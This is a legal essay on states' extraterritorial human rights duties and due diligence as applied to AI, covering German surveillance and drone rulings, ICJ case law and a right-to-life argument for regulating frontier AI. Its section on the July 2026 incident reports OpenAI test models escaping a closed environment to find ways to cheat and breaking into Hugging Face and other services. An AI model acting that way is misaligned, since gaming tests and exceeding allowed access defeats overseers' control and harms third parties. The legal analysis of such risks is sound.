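The statute failed partly for a technical reason. German law requires parliament to name any fundamental right that a statute restricts, and parliament had not named this one because it assumed that foreigners abroad did not have it. The Court let the statute stand until the end of 2021 so that parliament could replace it.

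The judgment gives foreigners less protection than it gives Germans. The service may still search foreign communications without suspicion, provided the law limits the purposes, the volume of data and the area covered. The constitution rules out "global and sweeping surveillance". The service may also target individual foreigners more easily than Germans, partly because Germans are more exposed to whatever German authorities do next. The degree of control over a person therefore still affects how much protection she gets, but not whether she has the right. That reasoning would not favour State A in the schoolteacher's case, since a drone puts her well within its reach.

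Some of the Court's conditions bear directly on AI. Parliament may have to regulate how the service uses algorithms, so that independent overseers can review them. The service told the judges that about 5% of its search terms targeted people of direct interest, for instance because they might be dangerous. The Court required a check resembling judicial review before the service targets such people. Everyone a model nominates for a strike belongs in this group, so an oversight body used to checking search terms might face thousands of names a week.

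The judges also required the German service, before it shares data with a foreign service, to satisfy itself that the recipient will not use the data to torture or kill people in violation of human rights or humanitarian law. A German agency could not feed intercepted messages into State A's targeting model without first making that assessment.

The Federal Constitutional Court returned to the subject in its *Order of 8 October 2024*, on searches for cyberthreats in messages between Germany and other countries. It held that such powers now intrude far more severely than those it reviewed in 1999, because of the role of modern communications technology. The same argument would apply to an AI model that can draw conclusions from messages no search term would have caught.

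These rulings bind only German authorities and interpret Germany's constitution, not a human rights treaty. Still, they show that a government can run a foreign intelligence service while being legally bound to respect the rights of the people it watches.

### Ramstein and the duties of a host state

Unlike the surveillance cases, which concern a state's own actions, the Ramstein case concerned a state that let an ally use its territory. In August 2012 an American drone strike hit the Yemeni village of Khashamer (ECCHR, *No responsibility, no consequences*, 2025). Two Yemenis who lost relatives in the strike sued in Germany, because the signals that steered American drones passed through a satellite relay station at the American air base in Ramstein. Pilots in the United States cannot control drones over Yemen directly because of the curvature of the earth (GPIL, *Federal Administrative Court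 rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). The United States had told the German defence ministry about its plans for the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany had raised no objection.

The claimants wanted Germany to stop the United States from using the base for these strikes. A court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015. In 2019 a higher court in Münster partly agreed with the claimants and ordered the government to make sure the strikes complied with international law, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed that ruling in 2020.

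The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case on 15 July 2025. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, reproduce its official summary. Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even in cases that involve other countries. Nobody can sue on this mandate alone. It becomes a specific duty, which a foreigner abroad can enforce, if two conditions hold:

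- **Connection.** The case has a sufficient connection to German state authority. This takes a specific contribution of some weight, which the court assesses in the light of all the circumstances.
- **Serious danger.** There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules of humanitarian law or human rights law that protect life. Weighty evidence must make such violations a serious fear and not merely a possibility.

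The claim failed because the judges did not find a danger of systematic violations. They found the American interpretation of the law on whom a state may target and how many civilian deaths it may accept defensible, and found that American practice stayed within it. Accounts differ on whether they decided if there was enough connection to Germany. Frau and Brunner write that the relay station was enough, since it was permanent infrastructure with a central role in the strikes. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the Court left Germany's constitutional responsibility open.

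The danger condition is difficult to meet. Past violations can be evidence but are not enough on their own. Judges must also give great weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is defensible, and governments rarely conclude that their main military ally is systematically breaking the law. *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) says the Court recognised for the first time that such a duty could exist in a purely foreign case, but missed the chance to let judges enforce it properly.

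A later case supports that criticism. In February 2026 the Court declined to hear a complaint by a Palestinian in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. According to a critical post on Völkerrechtsblog, the Court repeated the Ramstein principles but did not test whether the case met them.

### From a message to a strike

The schoolteacher's case shows how the tests differ. State A's intelligence service taps a cable where it comes ashore in State A and copies the messages of everyone in State B. A model in a State A data centre reads them and estimates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. The teacher scores highly because she often writes to a cousin who is a fighter. An officer spends less than a minute on her file and approves the strike. A drone steered through a relay station in State D then kills her.

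To compare the tests, suppose that State A and State D have accepted both the European Convention and the ICCPR and have constitutions like Germany's.

| Step | Paragraph 63 (life) | *Wieder* (privacy) | German judgment of 2020 | Ramstein (duty of State D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A copies her messages | Probably not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| The model reads and scores them | Met if the scores feed a strike list | Met | Met | Not met |
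| The officer approves the strike | Met | Met, for the use of her messages | Met, for the use of her messages | Not met by this step alone |
| The drone kills her | Met | Not met | Probably met | Met only if there is a serious danger of systematic violations |

Copying her messages does not yet affect her life directly. But once the service uses the scores to choose targets, a high score puts her in foreseeable danger. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state can violate the right to life by creating such a threat, even if nobody dies. The officer's approval does not make the effect less direct, because approving targets is part of the same operation.

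The result is strangest under *Wieder*, where State A would have to respect the teacher's privacy when it read her messages, but perhaps not her right to life when it killed her, because she dies in State B. The European Court could avoid this by treating a planned killing of one chosen person like the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, which it held was within Russia's jurisdiction. But in that case it relied on an element of proximity, and a drone pilot on another continent is not close to the target in the usual sense. The Court's 2025 judgment on Russia's attacks across Ukraine makes a finding of jurisdiction somewhat more likely, though that case concerned a campaign to seize territory.

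The German judgment of 2020 avoids the anomaly. Its holding covers only surveillance and press freedom, but its reasoning extends to anything the state's own authorities do to a person. It would be odd to apply that reasoning when they read her email but not when they kill her.

State D's position depends on what it can find out. One mistaken killing would not show a danger of systematic violations. But a model applies the same criteria to everyone, so if it treats regular contact with a fighter as proof of membership, the mistake will recur across the whole country. This could make systematic violations easier to prove than when many analysts each use their own judgment. To prove them, someone in State D would have to see the criteria, which State A will probably keep secret, or collect enough evidence about the dead.

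None of this decides whether State A acted unlawfully. If there is an armed conflict, writing to a cousin does not make the teacher a lawful target, and State A would have to explain what it did to verify her status. If there is no armed conflict, State A would have to show that she posed an imminent threat to life, and there is no sign of that in her messages.

Of the four tests in the table, only paragraph 63 interprets a treaty that either of the leading states, the United States and China, has ratified, and only the United States has ratified it. The European rulings could still matter indirectly, because an American operation may depend on a relay station in Germany or on messages that a European agency collected, and the European governments involved have duties of their own.

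### Influence through ordinary products

Most of the ways State A's AI would change lives abroad fall outside all of these tests. A translator in State B may lose her work to a cheap model, and children there may learn history from a tutoring app that reflects State A's view of the world. In neither case has anyone died or had their messages intercepted, and no official of State A has acted against the translator or the children. Only the view that a state owes duties to the people its actions affect would help the translator much.

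It is less clear how the treaties apply to elections. Suppose millions of voters in State B ask a chatbot from State A about the candidates, and the company tilts the answers. The tests do not cover the company's conduct if it acts alone. If State A's intelligence service obtains the voters' conversations from servers in State A, *Wieder* should protect their privacy. If State A's government secretly orders the company to favour one candidate, the order is an act of the state, and the German court's broader reasoning might extend to it. A voter would still have to identify a right that State A had violated. The ICCPR gives citizens a right to take part in genuine elections, but State A does not run elections in State B, and a voter could hardly prove that a slightly slanted answer had changed her vote.

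## The duty to prevent harm to other states, and whether it covers AI

Human rights treaties protect people abroad only if they are within a state's jurisdiction. If thieves steal a model from State A and use it to shut down hospitals in State B, the patients are probably not within State A's jurisdiction. The older no-harm rule avoids this difficulty because it is a duty that states owe to each other. A state must not let activities under its control cause significant harm to other states. Under this rule the victim is State B, so it doesn't matter whether State A controlled the patients. Verfassungsblog's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2024) applies the same reasoning to migrants, who are often outside the jurisdiction of the state that harms them.

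The no-harm rule is part of customary international law, so it binds both the United States and China, whichever Covenant each has ratified. But the claim belongs to State B's government, not to the patient, and lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers more than environmental harm.

### A smelter, a minefield and a river

In the 1920s and 1930s a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let it be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. A private company ran the dangerous activity, as with most frontier AI, yet Canada had to answer for it. But Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay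 for damage, so the tribunal had little need to work out when a state is at fault.

The ICJ dealt with fault in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. It wrote that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate another state's rights.

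The Court let Britain rely more freely on inference to show what Albania knew, because a state that controls a place also controls the evidence there. It did not presume that Albania knew everything that happened on its territory. But Albania had been watching the channel closely, and nobody could have mined it unseen. State B would need similar leeway, since the records of how thieves reached the model would all be in State A.

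In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must pass laws, enforce them and supervise the companies they apply to. Argentina won only on procedure, because Uruguay had authorised the mills without first giving the information that a treaty required. Argentina could not prove unlawful pollution, and the mill that had already opened stayed open. State B might also find it easier to prove that State A failed to consult it than that State A was careless.

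### Why a dominant state would owe more

The effort that due diligence requires of a state depends partly on what the state can do. The leading authority is the ICJ's 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. The Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. It measured that duty by a state's "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the crime. This capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and on its political and other links with those people. Serbia had armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces, so the Court expected more of it than of a distant country.

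Serbia's duty to act began as soon as it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway, because several states acting together might have succeeded even if one state alone could not.

On this reasoning, a state close to AI dominance, such as State A, would owe more care than any other, because it hosts the developers, can inspect their data centres and can refuse them permission to train a model. State B can do none of this. State A's duties would grow with its lead, even if it did nothing else abroad.

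This argument has limits. Capacity means influence over a particular danger, and State A's lead may give it little influence over a careless laboratory in a rival country. The Court also stressed that a state may act only within international law, so State A could not cite the judgment as permission to sabotage the rival's chips. Serbia paid no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide.

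The Court also warned that it was not establishing a general rule for every treaty or norm that requires states to prevent something. That warning now matters somewhat less, because in 2025 the Court relied on the same judgment to explain what states must do about climate change.

### The parts of due diligence in the climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. It contains the Court's most detailed account of due diligence. The Court applied the duty to prevent environmental harm to the climate system as a whole, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, such as damage from fumes. The opinion is not binding, but it describes what the Court takes existing customary law to be.

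The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, and the Court judges a risk by its probability and severity together. The Maastricht Principles, by contrast, leave severity out of their test for a "real" risk. Under the no-harm rule, a small chance that AI would kill millions could count, and the more serious the possible harm, the more care a state must take.

The ICJ also held that due diligence requires states to pursue the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A state that lacks the means to obtain it may have an excuse, but State A would not. The harder problem is that there is no consensus on AI risk like the one that let the Court call the climate risk "indisputably established". The UN has announced a 40-member expert panel on AI, according to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, and the panel's assessments might eventually help to produce such a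 consensus.

Scientific disagreement would not excuse State A in the meantime. The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence and adopted the law of the sea tribunal's view that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Repeated warnings from the engineers who build a system would probably meet this low threshold. Uncertainty affects how much the state must do, so when the evidence is thin, its duty might require testing and security but not a ban.

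The Court said that a state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and must apply them to both public and private operators. States should use readily available technology that reduces the risk. Non-binding standards can also help establish what reasonable care involves. For example, if most developers already test models for hacking ability before release, State A could hardly call such tests unreasonable.

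According to the United Nations text, states with more wealth and skill must meet a higher standard of diligence, but a poorer state must still do what its own means allow. For climate change, the Court also considered past emissions. AI has no obvious equivalent, though one could argue that a state that subsidised a risky industry should do more to control it.

The procedural duties are to assess the risk beforehand and, where necessary, to notify other states and consult them in good faith. Each state decides in its own law what an assessment must include, but the assessment must be proportionate to the likely harm and cover cumulative effects. State A therefore could not assess twenty data centres separately and ignore what they make possible together.

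The Court treats diligence as an objective matter, so the minister in State A who refused three more months of security work could not prove that the state had been diligent by declaring that he found the risk acceptable. He also could not rely on the fact that a company had trained the model. The Court explained that a state which fails to regulate a company is responsible for its own failure, so the company's conduct does not need to be treated as the state's. The failure is a breach even without proof of damage, but to get compensation, State B would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the failure and its losses.

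The opinion's reasoning on who can invoke a breach is harder to apply to AI. The Court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no special damage can invoke a breach. It reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A hospital's computers are not a commons, so this reasoning would fit a loss of control over AI that endangered everyone much better than a theft that harmed one country.

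### What the Court said about human rights treaties

The ICJ also discussed human rights, and both sides of the jurisdiction dispute can cite what it said. It found that climate change may impair rights including life, health, privacy and an adequate standard of living, and that states must take measures to protect these rights, including by regulating companies. It described a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as a human right essential to enjoying other rights.

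The Court was much more cautious about people abroad. It repeated its 2004 findings that both Covenants can apply where a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, but it declined to decide when a state exercises such jurisdiction, because the answer depends on each treaty. It endorsed neither the Inter-American Court's test, which is based on control over the source of harm, nor the European Court's refusal to adopt such a test.

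Another passage may help people abroad more. The Court held that human rights law and the customary duties "inform each other", so states must take their human rights obligations into account when they carry out their duty to prevent harm. State A might therefore have to give special weight to deaths and untreated illness when it decides how much care it owes State B. This would not give the patient a claim of her own. In the Court's view, whether an individual can bring one depends on the particular treaty.

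### Whether the duty covers every activity

All of this concerns the environment, but the main danger from a stolen model is not environmental. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) points out that the ICJ treats due diligence as a standard attached to some other obligation, not as an obligation in itself. So anyone applying it to AI must first find a duty for it to attach to.

One answer is that the duty already exists and covers everything. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which experts produced in 2017 at the initiative of a NATO-affiliated centre, derives a general principle from the sentence in *Corfu Channel*. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, rely instead on a "patchwork" of protective duties. Two of these, the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule, are general, and they do not confine the no-harm rule to pollution.

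*A general obligation of due diligence in international law* (EJIL: Talk!, 2024) sets out the case against a general duty to prevent harm. *Corfu Channel* was mostly about the right of ships to pass through a strait, and the Court did not elaborate on its famous sentence, which forbids a state to "knowingly" allow harmful acts but does not require it to prevent them. States have also negotiated separate rules for particular dangers, which they would have had little reason to do if a general duty already covered them all.

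The post adds that a general duty would reach banking crises, epidemics, foreign broadcasts and refugee movements, and might require the United States to prevent people from using ChatGPT for harassment or political disinformation abroad. If it did, affected states could respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. Disputes over software might then escalate.

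This list is a weaker objection than it looks. The *Corfu Channel* duty protects a state's rights, and a country whose exports fall because of a foreign banking crisis has not necessarily lost anything it had a right to. Due diligence also requires only reasonable effort, so the United States would not breach it each time someone misused a chatbot. The argument from separate treaties has also been weaker since 2025, when the ICJ held that the climate treaties do not displace the customary duty to prevent harm.

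The objection about "knowingly" is much stronger. If *Corfu Channel* is the only general rule, State A must act once it learns that thieves are running its stolen model from a data centre on its territory, but it had no duty to require better security beforehand. A duty to guard against risks in advance has to come from the no-harm rule, and nearly all the authority for that rule concerns the environment. A narrow duty to stop known harm therefore probably applies to AI already, while a wider duty of prevention is plausible but unproven.

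### The 2001 articles and physical harm

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities are the nearest thing to a code of prevention, though they are not a treaty. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk (quoted in UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*).

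The articles suit frontier AI in several ways. Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, and many researchers describe loss of control over AI as the second kind of risk. Under article 14, a state may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. State A could therefore warn State B about a model without revealing details that would help someone steal it. Article 10 lets states weigh an activity's benefits against its risks, while Maastricht Principle 13 does not.

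Article 8 would be harder to accept. After notifying State B, State A would have to wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. That delay is modest for a dam, but a government that believes its rival is four months behind might lose its lead by waiting.

But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The ILC's commentary excludes the effects of monetary and economic policy, so the articles do not protect a translator who loses her work to a foreign model. They would cover diesel fumes from a data centre's generators, though such pollution is not people's main fear about AI. The hospital is a borderline case. The patients' deaths are physical, but the commentary requires harm to arise from the physical nature of the activity, and here the harm reaches them through code. On their ordinary reading, the articles therefore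 exclude most cyber harm, although customary international law could cover more.

### What states say about cyber operations

States' statements about hacking are the best evidence of how they see the wider duty. The positions below date from 2019 to 2024 and are among those that EJIL: Talk! collects.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Support for a binding duty | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, and the African Union in a common position |
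| Too little state practice to establish a binding duty | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Language that fits a voluntary norm | Australia, Canada, China |

Neither of the two leading AI states accepts a binding duty. The United States wrote in 2021 that it had "not identified the state practice" that would support a general one. Such statements have a practical purpose, because a state that persistently objects to a new custom while it is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. They would be less useful if the duty dates from 1949, because a state cannot escape an established custom by objecting later.

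The African Union's position is significant because it has 55 members. But most states have published no position, and the supporters disagree about what the duty requires. The Czech Republic considers that a state must act if it knows, or should reasonably be expected to know, of harmful activity. Norway accepts a similar test but, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations and therefore no duty to monitor everything on a state's networks. Ireland regards due diligence as a binding rule, but acknowledges in its statement on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal that states lack a shared understanding of when a state "should have known" and of how far it must act in advance. A claim about AI would depend most on these two points.

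The International Law Commission (ILC) added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, to lead the study (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings described due diligence as being at a crossroads and asked whether the climate opinion had "opened the door" to a general duty not to harm other states. Her first report is dated 4 March 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the commission, called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law. The ILC often takes a decade over such topics and cannot bind states, but the ICJ frequently relies on its work.

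### The July 2026 incident

A recent case shows how the duty might work in practice. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*). OpenAI had been testing the models, one of them unreleased, when they left the closed test environment to find information that would help them cheat. Nobody had told them to attack the platform. A week later, OpenAI said the models had also got into accounts on four other services, which it did not name (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies*).

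OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a claim would need harm in another country. If one of the four unnamed services was French, the two countries would disagree about the law, because France has supported a binding duty in cyberspace since 2019 and the United States denies that one exists.

France would first have to show that it suffered enough harm. The *Tallinn Manual* requires "serious adverse consequences" for another state, and a few compromised accounts would probably fall short. The ILC's articles set a lower threshold of "significant" harm, which means more than detectable, but they also require physical consequences. If the accounts had controlled a water system and the models had shut it down, France would meet both thresholds.

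The next obstacle would be showing that the United States knew about the break-in. *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself did not realise at first what had happened, so the American government probably did not know while the break-in was under way. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, this lack of knowledge would excuse the government until it found out. Norway's test also favours the United States, because a state is less likely to be at fault for missing a highly sophisticated operation than for missing well-known malware.

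The arguments would be more evenly balanced under a duty of prevention, because that duty requires knowledge of the risk, not of the particular attack. The US government knew a good deal about the risk. O'Brien reports that concern about the hacking abilities of advanced models had led President Trump to sign an order in June creating a framework for officials to vet them for up to a month before public release. France could cite the order as evidence that the United States had foreseen the general danger, while the United States could cite it as evidence of diligence. But this incident happened during an internal test, and vetting models before release does not make such tests safe.

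The United States could have required developers to keep dangerous tests physically disconnected from the internet, have outsiders check the barriers, and report an escape within hours. These rules would have applied to only a handful of companies, so Norway's objection to monitoring all cyber activity does not apply to them. It is doubtful that due diligence required such rules before July. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said this might be the first incident of its kind, and a court would hesitate to blame a government for not legislating against something that may never have happened before.

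If the duty exists, American officials would also have had to notify France promptly once they knew that the models had entered a French system. OpenAI's public statements would not have met that obligation, because they did not identify the services and because a state owes the warning to another state. Just Security notes that international responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and that AI agents may act unpredictably. Unpredictability is now a much weaker defence for escapes from a test environment, because the standard of care rises with new knowledge. Since July 2026, every government that hosts a frontier laboratory has known that a model under test can break out and attack third parties.

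## Building frontier AI: what the right to life requires of the states that host it

Only State B's government can invoke the no-harm rule, but the right to life belongs to individuals, including State A's own residents, who would also die if an AI system escaped human control and wiped out humanity. In 2025 Druzin and colleagues used this right to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, State A breaks the law when it lets companies train such systems without adequate safeguards, even if no harm results.

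### The argument for a duty to regulate

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, and experts disagree about whether it will.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state that fails to act against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives. Precaution applies to this duty, so a threat need not be certain or imminent.
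4. The duty covers threats that private companies create and threats that cross borders.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI that might cause extinction.

Druzin and colleagues place extinction among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they do not claim it is likely. But they cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which more than a third of respondents believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

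They also make a shorter argument about AI that a government builds itself. The right to life forbids a state to kill arbitrarily, which includes killing out of proportion to any legitimate aim. No aim could justify extinction, so a state must take precautions against it. This argument is incomplete, because risking an outcome is different from causing it. No aim could justify crashing a full airliner either, but governments may run airlines because they only have to justify a small risk of a crash. State A likewise has to justify the risk it takes, and the size of that risk matters a great deal.

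In any case, private companies build most frontier models, so the argument depends mainly on the duty to protect people from what others do.

### Whether precaution is a general principle of law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a non-binding text on the environment and development. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Treaties on the climate and biodiversity contain similar wording. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2025 the ICJ treated it as part of the due diligence states owe in protecting the environment.

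Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to AI even though the danger is not environmental, because the principle has spread to other fields and always aimed to protect human life. A WTO agreement, for example, lets states restrict food imports provisionally while the evidence is incomplete, and an EU court has extended precaution from the environment to medicines. But they acknowledge contrary authority. The WTO's Appellate Body observed in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", and in 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative ruling that made it part of general international law.

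In these examples, governments and courts adopted precaution for one subject at a time. When states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, they agreed only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They did not address extinction, which is some evidence that they did not think a general principle already required them to prevent it.

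Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may permit states to act without requiring them to. The Rio wording rules out one excuse for delay but does not require states to regulate. The international lawyer James Crawford thought it could be read as justifying precautionary rules, while Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge at the ICJ, thought it might oblige states to adopt them. On Crawford's reading, State A could block imports of a dangerous foreign model on the advice of a respected minority of scientists, but would have no duty to restrain its own laboratories.

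Druzin and colleagues would also keep every AI product off the market until its developer shows that its potential harms are fully understood. Drug regulation works roughly this way, a comparison that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made in a speech. He pointed out that a new drug can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review, and asked whether AI receives the same care. But a drug company only has to show that its product is safe enough for particular patients at a particular dose. Nobody could fully understand the effects of a general AI model, so the proposed standard would amount to a ban on such models.

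International law does not yet support that standard. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues accept that the idea does not have enough international support.

### Precaution as part of the right to life

The argument is stronger if the right to life itself requires precaution, because it then does not need a separate, general precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the UN Human Rights Committee's non-binding General Comment 36.

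Paragraph 7 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 extends the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. Paragraph 22 applies the duty to activities on a state's territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. Paragraph 62, which concerns the environment, says only that states should pay due regard to the precautionary approach. Paragraphs 7 and 22 therefore support a duty to regulate AI more strongly than paragraph 62 does. If a court found that AI might foreseeably kill on a large scale, it could find such a duty without relying on precaution, because a danger can be foreseeable even if officials don't think it likely.

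*Billy v Australia*, which the Committee decided in 2022, helps less than the article suggests. Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas threatened their lives. Druzin and colleagues cite the decision to show that the Committee considers threats 10 to 15 years away. It did consider them, but the islanders lost on the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect them or, if necessary, relocate them. (They won on their rights to home and family life and to their culture.)

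State A could argue that it has time too, but that depends on forecasts, which vary enormously. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, State A has much less time than Australia had, and relocation would not help.

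The main obstacle is *Osman v United Kingdom*, a 1998 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 he wounded the boy and shot his father dead. The family argued that the police had ignored months of warning signs. The Court held that the police had a duty to act only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. It found that they had not violated the right to life. The risk of losing control over AI would fail this test because it is not immediate and threatens nobody in particular.

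In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), by contrast, the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The Court held that a state must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must make the people in charge take practical steps to protect lives.

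The Court applies different tests to different duties. This describes the case law more accurately than Druzin and colleagues' account of a movement from a restrictive test to a precautionary one. *Osman* concerns steps to protect particular people from a particular danger, while the duty to regulate dangerous activities applies before any such danger appears. *Osman* is therefore a serious obstacle to a claim that State A should have stopped one company's training run, but a much smaller one to a claim that State A needs a law on training runs.

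Still, everyone knew that methane explodes, and the Court found that the risk at the tip was real and immediate. A later case, *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), is more helpful. Criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste near Naples for decades. The Court took a precautionary approach and held that Italy had to protect residents even though scientists could not establish how the pollution had affected each of them. But the uncertainty was about the effects on particular people, not about whether toxic waste can kill, so extending the judgment to AI would mean applying it where experts dispute whether the danger exists.

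### How much the experts disagree

Druzin and colleagues compare AI today with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is only partly right. By 1991 scientists had understood for decades how carbon dioxide traps heat, and mainly disagreed about how fast the planet would warm and how much of the warming was natural. Disputes about AI are often about whether a system would ever try to escape human control, and whether it could do much harm if it did.

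The evidence has grown since the article appeared. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the platform Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full access to one, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents. These incidents show that models can escape a test environment, which is an early step in many accounts of how humans might lose control, but not that a model could kill everyone. A court could reasonably treat them as enough evidence to require better containment without accepting any forecast of extinction.

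### A small chance of a vast loss

Suppose State A faces the following dangers over the next year. The figures are invented.

| | Explosion at a rubbish tip | Attack on hospitals with a stolen model | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 40 | 200 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths (chance times deaths) | 20 | 10 | 800,000 |
| Real and immediate risk (*Osman*) | Met | Probably not met | Not met |
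| Reasonably foreseeable threat (paragraph 7) | Met | Met | Arguable |
| Precaution | Not needed, because the danger is well understood | Met | Met if some evidence supports the estimate |

Loss of control accounts for 40,000 times as many expected deaths as the explosion, but it is the only danger that plainly fails the *Osman* test. The Court designed the test to avoid placing an impossible burden on the police. It suits that purpose but is a poor guide to which industries a state should regulate.

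Expected deaths are also a poor guide when the probability is a guess. If the true chance of losing control is one in a billion, the expected deaths fall to eight, fewer than at the tip. It is hard to imagine evidence today that could distinguish one in a billion from one in 10,000. A precautionary test avoids relying on the exact figure. The first step is to establish whether there are plausible indications of a grave danger, and the second is to decide what can reasonably be done about it. Without the first step, anyone could demand regulation by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

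The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while there is no consensus that it threatens humanity's existence. The expected benefits can outweigh the risk. If the same model had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to medicines that would save 10 million lives over 20 years, it would save a million lives in expectation, more than the 800,000 it puts at risk.

But State A can also train the model later. If a year of safety work would halve the chance of losing control, it would save 400,000 expected lives, while a year without the medicines would lead to about 50,000 deaths. The Rio wording calls for "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way to reduce a danger, and the safety work would easily qualify.

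McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases he favours a large margin of safety, under what he calls an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle".

### The fear of a reckless rival

A minister who wants to win the AI race can also appeal to precaution. If a careless rival built the first extremely powerful system, the harm might be irreversible, so the minister could argue that State A must not wait for proof before trying to build one first. This illustrates Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle can forbid both acting and failing to act.

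Suppose State A's system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries a 10 in 10,000 chance. If State A's success made the rival stop, going ahead would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000. If the rival carried on anyway, the total risk would rise to about 11 in 10,000, and higher still if State A's haste led the rival to drop its safeguards. The minister's case therefore depends on the prediction that the rival would stop, and a government that believes it is four months behind seems unlikely to give up.

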